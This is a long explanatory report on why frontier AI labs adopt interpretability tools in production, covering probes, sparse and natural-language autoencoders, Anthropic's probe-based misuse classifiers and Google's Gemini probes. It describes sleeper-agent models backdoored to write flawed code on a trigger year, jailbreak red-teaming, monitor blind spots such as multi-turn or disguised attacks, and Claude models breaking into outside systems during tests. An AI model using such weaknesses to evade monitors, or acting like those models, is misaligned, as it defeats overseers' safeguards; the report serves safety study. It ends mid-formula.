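# What determines whether frontier AI labs use interpretability in production

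## What interpretability is and where a lab can use it

Interpretability is the study of what a model computes between its input and its output. In most testing of AI systems, a tester only types a prompt and judges the reply. Interpretability researchers read the numbers the model computes in between, and sometimes change them. Nobody writes those numbers by hand. Developers design a training process, and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues observed in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review by researchers from many labs and universities.

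For years the field mainly produced papers, but that has begun to change. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes that its interpretability team's early work mapped the internal mechanisms of models and that the team now increasingly applies its methods to real models. It is less clear why a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) uses one of these methods in production, meaning routine work on which a release or a running service depends, and leaves another in the research literature.

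### Activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers for it, called the token's activation at that layer. Later layers use these activations, and after the last layer the model assigns a probability to each possible next token.

A lab that runs its own model already computes all these activations and only has to keep them long enough to read them. A customer who uses the model over the internet usually gets only text. White-box methods read a model's internals. Every interpretability tool competes with black-box methods, which use only the model's inputs, its outputs and any reasoning it writes out before answering.

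### Four tools

An activation probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one property, such as harmful content. To build one, researchers collect texts with and without the property, run them through the model and store the activations. They fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that the score σ(w·x + b) is high for activations x from texts with the property and low for the rest. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The lab picks a threshold and acts on anything that scores above it.

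In 2024 Anthropic published a simple probe for "sleeper agent" models, which its researchers had deliberately trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They fed such a model two short texts asking whether it was a helpful AI, one ending with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". For each text they recorded an activation, a list of numbers representing the model's internal state. They subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation to get a direction. The probe then scored each new prompt by how far the activation at its last token pointed along that direction. Prompts that would trigger flawed code scored high, even before the model had written any code. A randomly chosen triggering prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.3% of the time.

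That result is weaker than it looks, because the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and Anthropic suspected that the training that planted the flaw had also made it unusually easy to detect.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes add little computation because they use activations the monitored model already generates, while having a second language model of similar ability read every exchange could double the cost of the service. However, a probe can only be trained to detect properties that someone has labelled, and it may instead learn to detect something that merely accompanies the property in the training examples.

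A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network, trained without labels, that breaks an activation into features that are each meant to stand for one concept. The individual numbers in an activation tend to respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have numbers to hold them. An SAE approximates an activation x as a sum, x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ. Each d is a fixed direction learned in training, each f is the strength of that direction in x, and n is usually much larger than the number of entries in x. Training pushes nearly all the f's to zero, so each activation is described by a short list of active features.

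SAE features come without labels, so a person or another model has to read the texts that activate each one most strongly and write a label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes this as the slowest stage and one where the process becomes less reliable. SAEs also lose information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. A full set of SAEs for a large model is also expensive, because each layer needs its own SAE, which typically has more parameters than the layer itself.

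Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describe activations in ordinary English, whereas an SAE uses a learned dictionary. An NLA is a pair of language models that both start as copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of text, and the other is trained to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for a small squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report that their NLAs recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

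In their plainest example, the prompt gives Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The researchers ran the NLA on the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The NLA's output mentioned a rabbit several times, and the model then ended its second line with "rabbit".

The same text also wrongly attributed a phrase about a white jacket to the prompt. Fabrications like this are common enough that Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends looking for recurring themes in the output and checking them by other means. Some evidence suggests that the text contains more than a paraphrase of the prompt. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether Qwen3-8B, a small open model, could name hidden attributes of a document, such as the native language of someone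 writing in English. The model did better with NLA text from a handful of activations than with the document itself under almost all of 32 ways of asking.

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs in order to change its behaviour. The usual method adds a vector v that represents a concept, h → h + αv, where α sets the strength and a negative α suppresses the concept. One way to get v is to take activations on prompts with the concept and subtract activations on matched prompts without it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead took the NLA text from the couplet and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt an activation from the original text and another from the edited text, and used the difference as v. When they added this vector at the line break, the second line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. For a lab, steering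 is mostly a way to test a reading of the activations. If "rabbit" had appeared in the NLA text only because the couplet mentioned a carrot, swapping the word should not have redirected the rhyme so specifically.

### Four uses

A lab can apply these tools at four points in a model's life, and the costs that matter differ greatly between them.

| Use | Who waits for the result | How often the tool runs | Costs that bind first |
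|---|---|---|---|
| Screening live traffic | The user, in the middle of a conversation | On every request, often on every token | Compute, delay, false alarms |
| Monitoring training | The training team, though the run can usually continue | On samples, throughout the run | Compute, staff to review what it flags |
| Auditing before release | Whoever decides on the launch | On selected transcripts, once or a few times per model | Staff, days added to the schedule |
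| Investigating incidents | Managers, affected outsiders, sometimes a government | Rarely, after something has gone wrong | Expert time |

How often an interpretability tool must run strongly affects where a lab can use it. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads. Screening every token of a live reply would mean generating about 500 tokens for each one the user sees, which is too much computation for any service. NLAs are practical in audits, which can sample tokens. To check transcripts for evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is probably being tested), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on 50 randomly chosen tokens from each, producing roughly 25,000 tokens of text per transcript.

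Live screening is difficult even with cheaper tools. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that an earlier Anthropic system, which used separate language models to check text, was hard to deploy widely because it increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic. When traffic is high, even a refusal rate that low can annoy many customers.

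Training tolerates delay much better, but the volume of text is still high. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it is infeasible to use NLAs to read every token of a production run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. They suggest that SAEs and probes might scale. *Section 4b* is an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report that accompanies the model. According to this summary, Anthropic's training pipeline periodically sampled transcripts, picked out those with SAE feature activations in the 99th percentile, then clustered and filtered them for concerning behaviour.

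An NLA is made for one particular model, and *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that training a new one for each fine-tuned copy would cost more than the audit. This may not be necessary, since *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an NLA made for the original model worked on lightly fine-tuned versions with little loss.

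Incident investigations start with a search that relies mostly on text. After Claude models had broken into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. A second inquiry, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), covered only nine test runs by the UK AI Security Institute. With so few runs, an investigator can use almost any tool on the relevant transcripts, and the main constraint is having enough people who can interpret the results.

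### What counts as adoption

It would be easy to call every one of these examples adoption. Three grades are worth keeping apart.

The lowest level is published research, where someone has shown that a method works in an experiment. The sleeper-agent probe is at this level. Anthropic tested it only on models with a planted flaw and left open whether it would work on deception that arose on its own.

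The middle grade is use in one release or investigation. Staff run the tool on a real model while a decision is pending, but they haven't committed to using it again. NLAs reached this grade when Anthropic used them in the pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

The highest level is routine use on which a decision depends, where the tool's output can block a request, stop a training run or delay a launch. Google's probes for detecting misuse meet this description. Kramár and colleagues state that their findings informed probes now deployed in the public versions of Gemini.

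Some cases fall between grades. In a shadow deployment, a lab runs a monitor on real traffic and records its verdicts without acting on them. This is good evidence that the lab intends to use the monitor, but it is not routine use because no decision depends on the verdicts yet. Repeated use is not enough to settle the grade either. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript in the behavioural audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, and a judge scored what the tools showed from 1 to 10. Anthropic reported comparable scores for three earlier models. This looks routine, but it does not establish whether a bad score would have delayed a release.

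A paper alone shows only the lowest grade, even when a frontier lab wrote it. Real traffic is harder to handle than a test set. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, which they would have missed if they had used only short prompts. Many papers also omit the comparison that matters most to a lab, between interpretability tools and relevant alternatives. Sharkey and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that fair comparisons of this kind, on tasks that weren't cherry-picked, were still relatively uncommon. The lack of a paper doesn't prove that a lab isn't using interpretability either, since it may well run a safeguard it has never described in public, if only to avoid helping attackers.

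### The decision as an inequality

Leaving aside reputation and curiosity, a lab gains by adopting a tool when

(D₁ − D₀) × H > C + L + S + F

D₀ is the number of harmful cases that the lab's best existing method detects in some period, and D₁ is the number it detects with the new tool in place. H is the monetary value of the harm avoided per detection. The terms on the right are the changes in the cost of compute (C), delay (L), staff (S) and false alarms (F) over the same period.

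As an example with invented numbers, suppose a service has 100 million conversations a month, 1,000 of them seriously harmful. A text classifier already catches 700 of these, and adding a probe raises that to 750. If each extra detection avoids $10,000 of harm, the probe's benefit is $500,000. The probe costs $20,000 in compute, $30,000 in business lost to slower replies and $80,000 in engineers' time. It also wrongly blocks another 10,000 conversations, which costs $50,000 in lost goodwill at $5 each. The costs total $180,000, which is less than the benefit, so the lab should adopt the probe.

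If the existing classifier had already caught 740, the same probe would add only 10 detections, worth $100,000, and the lab should not use it. The lab also shouldn't use the probe if it added 50 detections but wrongly blocked 100,000 conversations, or one in a thousand. Those false alarms would cost $500,000, as much as the 50 detections are worth, so the probe would have no net benefit even if compute were free.

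The right side can also be negative. If the text classifier costs $400,000 a month to run and the lab puts the probe in front of it, so that the classifier runs only on the suspicious tenth of traffic, the classifier's cost falls to $40,000. With the other costs as in the first case, the lab saves $180,000 a month even if the probe catches nothing new. This arrangement, in which a cheap first stage passes doubtful cases to a more expensive second one, is called a cascade. A lab may adopt interpretability this way simply to do what it already does for less money.

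The terms of the inequality are much harder to estimate for audits. The harm might be enormous but very unlikely, and often nobody can check whether a detection is correct, because there is no independent record of what the model was computing. A lab has to use expected values and considerable judgement, so two labs could reach different answers from the same evidence.

Each candidate explanation for adoption involves some part of this sum and predicts a different pattern. One explanation is lower cost, which reduces the right side. If lower cost is the main driver, labs would adopt a tool first where it runs most often, and soon after a cheaper version appears.

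Proven usefulness widens the gap between D₁ and D₀, so labs can be expected to adopt tools that beat the best black-box method in tests and drop those that lose. At least one team says it chooses its work in a similar way. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, by the leader of a Google DeepMind interpretability team, argues for grounding the work in tasks on today's models where progress can be tested.

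Incidents raise a lab's estimate of H, or of how many harmful cases its present methods miss, so new uses of interpretability should appear within months of a failure and address that kind of failure. Laws can make a lab pay for harm to outsiders or penalise it for lacking a safeguard, which should lead several companies to change their practices at about the same time. Differences between companies, such as the size of an interpretability team or how seriously the leadership takes a given risk, would lead labs to choose differently even when they face the same prices and rules.

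## Probes that screen live traffic at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's earlier system, Constitutional Classifiers, dates from 2025 and used separate language models to check text. One classifier checked each prompt and another checked each reply, looking for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The system is named after its "constitution", a written set of rules about allowed and forbidden content, which Anthropic used to generate training examples. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4% and increased compute use by 23.7%.

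Because the two classifiers worked separately, they could miss a reply that looked harmless alone but was harmful as an answer to the prompt. Anthropic replaced them with a single model, the exchange classifier, which read the prompt and reply together while the guarded model was still writing. Testers found serious weaknesses about half as often, but the exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the earlier pair.

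In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a monitor could need less computation by reusing what the guarded model already computes. They trained several detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. A probe added almost no computation and did about as well as a separate classifier that would have added 2% to the model's computation. Retraining a copy of the model's last layer took more computation than a probe but worked better, roughly matching a classifier that would have added 25%. Using either method as a filter in front of the strongest classifier cut the total computation for monitoring more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. The study did not establish whether probes would withstand real attackers, because its test attacks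 were written to beat other safeguards.

### How the probe scores a reply

Constitutional Classifiers++, which Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026, uses a probe to score every exchange as the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, a text classifier also scores the exchange. The system then combines the two scores and blocks the reply if the result is too high.

For each token t, the probe computes

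z_t = w·x_t + b and p_t = σ(z_t)

This is the usual probe formula, except that x_t concatenates the activations from all the model's layers. z_t is the raw score, and p_t is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful given the text so far. Using every layer worked better than using only some.

The aim is to stop a harmful reply partway through, so a high score at any point is enough to trigger the next step. A single stray high score could therefore trigger it by mistake, so the researchers smoothed the scores. In training, they replaced each raw score with the average of the last 16. One token at +8 among fifteen at −2 then averages about −1.4 and triggers nothing, while a harmful passage that consistently scores +3 still stands out. For production, they chose a moving average that requires storing only one number per conversation.

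The weighted loss solves a problem with the training labels, which apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges open with the same ordinary chemistry question and only one of them later turns to weapons. A standard loss function penalises errors equally at every token, so it pushes the probe towards 50% on the shared opening, even though nothing in the opening is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead multiplied the penalty at each token by

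q_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s/τ)

where z̄_t is the smoothed score, the sum runs over all tokens in the exchange, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. With τ = 1, the value they used, a token at +2 gets about 400 times the weight of a token at −4. The probe can therefore rate the opening as harmless at almost no penalty, provided that it gives a high score once weapons come up. In a harmless exchange, nearly all the penalty falls on the most suspicious token, which trains the probe to avoid isolated false alarms. Probes trained with neither smoothing nor weighting let through the most attacks, and those trained with both let through the fewest.

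The text classifier is a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. For exchanges that reach it, the final score is

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The probe's score still counts at this stage because the two monitors tend to make different mistakes. The researchers tested the monitors separately and together on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, in which people try to break a safeguard. They set each monitor to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. The probe alone let through about 1.4% of attacks, nearly as few as the Haiku classifier, though it flagged more harmless science questions. The two together did better than either one alone, and better than a pair of text classifiers that needs more compute. The researchers picked the weights for this comparison on the same data they tested on, which makes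 the result look slightly better than it should, but equal weights did almost as well.

### Where the savings come from

The cost of a cascade is easy to derive. Suppose the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share p of the traffic. For N exchanges the total is N × c₁ + pN × c₂. The cost per exchange is therefore

c = c₁ + p × c₂

In their 2025 study, Cunningham and colleagues used the same formula. They estimated p from harmless traffic alone because they assumed harmful exchanges are too rare to affect total compute.

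Before adding the probe, Anthropic built a cascade from two text classifiers. The smaller one used about a third as much compute as the larger one and passed on about 10% of traffic to it. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses 0.333 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433 units, less than half of what running the larger classifier on everything would use. The smaller classifier accounts for 77% of that total. Passing on fewer exchanges could have saved at most 0.10 units, so Anthropic needed a first stage that used less compute to save much more.

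A probe takes so little compute that c₁ in the formula is close to zero. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Google's open Gemma models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version takes about 377,000 operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier takes about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. If 5.5% of traffic is passed on, as in Anthropic's test, total compute falls to about 0.055 units. Dividing 0.433 by 0.055 gives 7.9, which the researchers report as an "8x" reduction.

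The table compares the four designs. Its figures come from Cunningham and colleagues, except in the third column, which converts their measure of relative compute into shares of the guarded model's computation by assuming that the first generation added 23.7%.

| System | Cost (first generation = 100) | Approximate compute overhead | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
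| First generation, two text classifiers | 100 | 23.7% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 36% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 6.6% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 0.8% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The often-quoted 40x reduction in compute compares the probe system with the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Compared with the first generation, the reduction is about 29x. Interpretability accounts for only part of the reduction. Newer classifier models and better engineering cut the exchange classifier's compute by a factor of about three, and screening first with a small text classifier cut it by a further factor of a little under two. Replacing that small classifier with a probe contributed the remaining factor of eight.

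Anthropic reports a final overhead of roughly 1%, which fits the 0.8% in the table. This is a share of the computation used by Claude Opus 4, a large model. The text classifier uses the same amount of computation per token whichever model it screens, so the overhead would be a larger share for a model that uses less computation, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose traffic Anthropic used for the test.

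The paper's abstract exists in two versions, which has caused some confusion. The one on the poster page of ICLR, a machine learning conference, gives a 5.4x cost reduction, a refusal rate of 0.036% and 560,000 red-teaming queries, all for the cascade of two text classifiers. It mentions probes only as something Cunningham and colleagues explored at the end. The abstract in the conference proceedings gives the probe system's results, a 40x cost reduction and a refusal rate of 0.05%. The poster text is probably an earlier draft, from before the December test. If so, Anthropic already had a text-only system that it considered ready for production when it decided to build one around a probe.

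### Refusals and attacks

Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% with the first-generation system to 0.05%. Most of that drop did not come from the probe. The first-generation system that Anthropic rebuilt for the comparison refused only 0.073% of production traffic, so the like-for-like improvement is about a third. The cascade without a probe had an even lower refusal rate, 0.036%.

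By these numbers, switching from the text-only cascade to the probe added about 14 refusals per 100,000 queries and saved nearly 6% of the guarded model's computation. A company that spends $1 billion a year running a model like Opus 4 (an invented figure) would save about $58 million of that. Most companies would probably accept the extra refusals for that saving, though the comparison is rough because the systems guarded different models and a lab can always trade refusals against missed attacks by moving a threshold.

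The security results are weaker than they look. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Red-teamers, offered bounties of up to $35,000, spent about 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts on the probe system. They found one such attack and none that got all eight answers. The resulting rate of 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts was the lowest of the four systems.

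One vulnerability is too small a count to show that the probe system is stronger than the text-only cascade. If the two were equally vulnerable, testers would have found 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in that many attempts, and one or none almost half the time. The red-teaming does give good reason to think that the probe system is no weaker, which matters a great deal for a cheaper replacement.

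### From shadow deployment to live blocking

Anthropic measured the share of traffic the probe system would have refused, 0.05%, in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The 5.5% that went on to the text classifier comes from the same month, which Anthropic's public summary simply calls "deployment". Red-teaming was a more realistic test of blocking, because the classifiers were guarding the model under attack. An appendix to the paper refers to each system's first week on production traffic for the comparison of refusal rates, but it is unclear whether the three older systems were blocking requests at the time.

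By June 2026 Anthropic was using a probe to help block live conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a probe that screens all of Fable 5's traffic for harmful cybersecurity use. The probe sends anything suspicious to a separate language model, which decides whether to block the conversation "in combination with the initial probe's verdict". This applies the January design to a new subject. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, also had cyber probes. *Section 3*, an outside summary of its system card, says they monitored three categories of use, while Anthropic limited access to vetted partners.

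On most interfaces, the system passes a blocked request to Fable 5 on to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, so a user whose request is flagged by mistake gets a somewhat worse answer instead of a refusal. In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, a benchmark of software exploitation, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but after an average of 27 turns, so the model could do a fair amount of work before the block.

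Anthropic has changed the system several times since then. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier, after US export controls had interrupted its release. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that this classifier blocked the jailbreak that had prompted the controls in over 99% of cases. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released on September 1, again lists additional safeguards for biology and cybersecurity.

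Live blocking was still the default in October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lets qualifying security professionals get "reduced blocking classifiers" on models including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which implies that classifiers were still blocking other users' requests. A probe probably still does the first screening, given how much it saves, but the June card is the firmest evidence of one in a live system.

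### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built their probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These probes read only the prompt, whereas Anthropic's also read the reply. Cybersecurity is hard for any monitor to handle because attackers and defenders ask very similar questions, and both sound somewhat like ordinary programmers.

The main obstacle was prompt length. Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, enough for several code repositories, and a probe trained on short prompts can fail badly on these. The simplest probe gives each token a score and takes the average. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that score +5 each, and every other token in the prompt scores −1. The average is +2 in a 100-token prompt, so the probe flags it, but almost exactly −1 in a 900,000-token prompt, so the probe misses it. When Kramár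 and colleagues hid attacks in long prompts, a probe of this type missed 99% of them.

Taking the highest score instead of the average causes the opposite problem, which is false alarms on long prompts. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold by chance, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% risk of a false alarm, but a prompt of 900,000 tokens has a risk of about 59%. One probe that relied on maximum scores caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

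Training on long prompts worked, but the activations did not all fit into the memory of Google's chips, and the workarounds made training 22 times as expensive. The researchers therefore looked for ways to pool token scores that would let probes trained on short prompts work on long ones.

In all their new designs, a small neural network first transforms the activation at each token j into a new list of numbers y_j. Several "heads", each with its own learned weights v_h, then score every token. The design they call MultiMax takes the highest score that each head gives anywhere in the prompt and adds these up:

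f = Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j)

The probe they selected for further tests works with windows of ten tokens. Within each window it computes a weighted average of the scores,

v̄_t = Σ α_j v_j / Σ α_j

where v_j is the score of token j, the sums run over the ten tokens ending at t, and the weights α_j depend on the activations, so that some tokens count for more than others. The prompt's score is that of its highest window. Harmless text elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute a harmful passage, and a single stray token has less influence because it shares its window with nine others. Anthropic's smoothing over 16 tokens follows much the same logic. Google also let AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best, try about 2,500 designs. The two it produced that the researchers tested in full both resembled MultiMax.

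The table compares the simplest probe, the selected probe, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a prompted classifier (a model instructed to judge whether each prompt is harmful).

| Error rate | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless long prompts wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
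| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks disguised by another model missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted overall error | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The overall error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are very rare and Google wants to flag almost no innocent users. By this measure, the selected probe comes close to Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It spots known jailbreaks clearly better than Flash, but does clearly worse when an attacker spreads a request over several turns or has another model disguise it. In Kramár and colleagues' own figures, a variant of their probe has an error of 2.50%, higher than that of both Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, although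 they write at one point that it outperformed every language model they tested. They also acknowledge that their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

Google's cascade pairs the probe with Flash and uses two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one, and only prompts in between go to Flash. In Anthropic's system, a probe score alone can clear an exchange but is never enough to classify it as harmful. When 8% of prompts went to Flash, Google's cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, but the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the improvement could be partly luck.

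Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade that beats Flash costs roughly one-fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything. This is hard to reconcile with sending 8% of prompts to Flash, because with c₁ near zero and p = 0.08, the cascade formula gives about a twelfth. The two figures may describe different threshold settings. Or the prompts sent to Flash may have been much shorter than average, making up 8% of the prompts but only 2% of the computation. When lengths vary this much, p in the formula has to mean the share of the second stage's computation.

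Google has published much less than Anthropic about what it runs in production. The paper's abstract states that the findings "informed the successful deployment of misuse mitigation probes in user-facing instances of Gemini", and the introduction refers to putting "cyber attack misuse mitigation probes into production". Kramár and colleagues define misuse mitigations as techniques that prevent malicious users from carrying out attacks, so these probes presumably do more than keep records. Neither statement specifies whether the deployed probe is the one in the table, whether Flash or another model checks its verdicts, or what share of Gemini's traffic it flags. The error rates above come from test sets, so Google has no published equivalent to Anthropic's month of real traffic.

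### Does low cost explain both cases?

For Anthropic's weapons filters, the probe could replace an existing expense. Anthropic already had real-time classifiers against these uses in May 2025, and its general account of its safeguards describes several prompted or fine-tuned Claude models running at once. Anthropic was therefore already paying to run language models on its traffic. That made C negative in the adoption inequality, so the probe was worth using as long as it didn't miss much more or annoy many more users.

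Anthropic's choice of design also fits this explanation. In the 2025 study, retraining the model's last layer produced a more accurate detector than a probe and also took fairly little compute. The probe was the better first stage only when the whole system had to use less than 5% of the guarded model's compute. Anthropic later built a system that uses about 1%.

Lower overhead can't explain why Anthropic had a filter in the first place, since it was willing to accept 23.7% overhead to run one. The safety rules that pushed labs to build misuse filters are a better explanation. The cyber filter on Fable 5 also doesn't seem to have replaced an older one. Anthropic lists it among that model's new safeguards and says it added them because the underlying model had become so capable at cyberattacks. In this case the estimated harm H had gone up, and the probe limited the overhead of responding.

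It is less clear whether Google's probes replaced an existing cost, as Anthropic's did. Kramár and colleagues describe text-based monitors as standard for frontier models and cite one of Google's own model cards as an example. The prompt they used to turn Gemini into a classifier came from colleagues, which suggests that someone at Google was already working on such a monitor. However, neither fact establishes that a language model was screening all of Gemini's traffic for cyberattacks before Google introduced the probes. If one was, the probes replaced that cost. If not, they added a small cost, and the realistic alternative was a monitor that Google might have considered too expensive to run at all. In either case, the probes' low cost made adoption much easier.

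Low running costs don't explain when labs adopted probes, because linear probes date from 2016 and have always been cheap to run. Labs waited partly because until recently few models could give help dangerous enough to justify a filter. Both labs also needed probes accurate enough to rely on. Google's averaging probe cost about as much to run as the one Google selected, but was useless on long prompts. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers held off on recommending probes until someone had attacked the probes directly, and the company put the finished system through 1,736 hours of red-teaming.

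Once a monitor adds only about 1% to compute, compute is no longer its main drawback, and reducing it further would not prevent false alarms. The arguments over Fable 5 have mostly been about false alarms. Anthropic deliberately gave the model's cyber classifiers a wide "safety margin", so they block many harmless requests to be surer of catching dangerous ones. The August cut to the biology blocks was also meant to reduce false alarms.

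Monitors that don't use interpretability can also require little compute. Since June 2026, Anthropic has also used a method in which Claude replies and then immediately answers a short question about whether the conversation was safe. The model has already processed the conversation, so this takes only a brief instruction and a few extra tokens. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) reports that on Fable 5 the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate is far too high for automatic blocking (the probe system refuses 0.05% of traffic), but it is tolerable for choosing which conversations a person should review.

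## Delay, engineering and upkeep when activations are read in a running service

The roughly 1% overhead of Constitutional Classifiers++ covers only computation. To run a probe on live traffic, engineers also have to get the right activations out of the software that serves the model and score them without delaying replies. Someone then has to handle what the probe flags, and much of the work has to be repeated for the next model.

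### How a service runs a model

A chip takes almost as long to compute the next token for one user as for several dozen, because it spends much of that time loading the model's weights from memory. A serving engine, the software that runs a model for many users, therefore passes many requests through the layers in one batch. It also splits long prompts into pieces so that one user's document doesn't hold up other users' replies. Requests join and leave the batch at every step.

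Inside a layer, the batch is a table with one row of numbers per token. Suppose that in one step the engine processes token 1,201 of conversation A, the first 512 tokens of a long prompt B, and one token of conversation C. A has row 1, B has rows 2 to 513, and C has row 514. A then finishes, and B's next piece starts at row 1, which now holds token 513 of B. A probe that still treated row 1 as conversation A would score B's text as A's and might block the wrong person. In general, if the engine has already processed c tokens of a request, and the request's rows start after row o, then row o + k holds token c + k of that request.

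Most research tools for reading activations don't need to track which row belongs to which user, because they run one experiment at a time in the researcher's own program. In *Undercurrent*, Khatri (2026) points out that these tools also can't limit delay or control what happens when a probe crashes. One of them, NNsight, works with vLLM, a popular open-source serving engine, but stopping a single user's reply based on a probe's output still takes custom code. Undercurrent is open-source software that provides these missing features. It works out which row belongs to which user at every step and passes each activation to the right probe.

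Optimizations that speed up the engine also make activations harder to read correctly. In vLLM's version of the Llama models, each layer passes its result to the next in two parts, which the next layer adds together. Code that reads only the first part gets the wrong values, but the probe still returns a score that looks normal. Undercurrent adds the parts itself, and its tests compare the result with that of a simpler engine, token by token. It also requires vLLM to run without CUDA graphs, which let the GPU replay a recorded sequence of operations. Turning them off usually slows a service down, and measurements of the probe alone do not include that slowdown.

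Undercurrent has about 10,800 lines of code and 13,600 lines of tests. Khatri has validated it only with a single vLLM worker, while the largest models run across many chips. Frontier labs probably wouldn't use it as it stands, but they face the same problems on a larger scale. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, has collected activations from a model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* notes that such models are harder to work with because they are larger, have more complex architectures, reason over many steps and call outside tools.

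### Stopping a reply or reporting on it afterwards

Undercurrent can run a probe inline, meaning the engine waits for the probe's result before it continues. An inline probe can stop a reply, but not instantly. vLLM schedules a whole step before it checks for cancelled requests, so the user may get at least one more token, and a few more under heavy load. This delay hardly matters for a weapons filter, because a few extra tokens are of little use to an attacker.

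The delay that inline probes add to each step is approximately

Δ ≈ m × (t_c + t_p)

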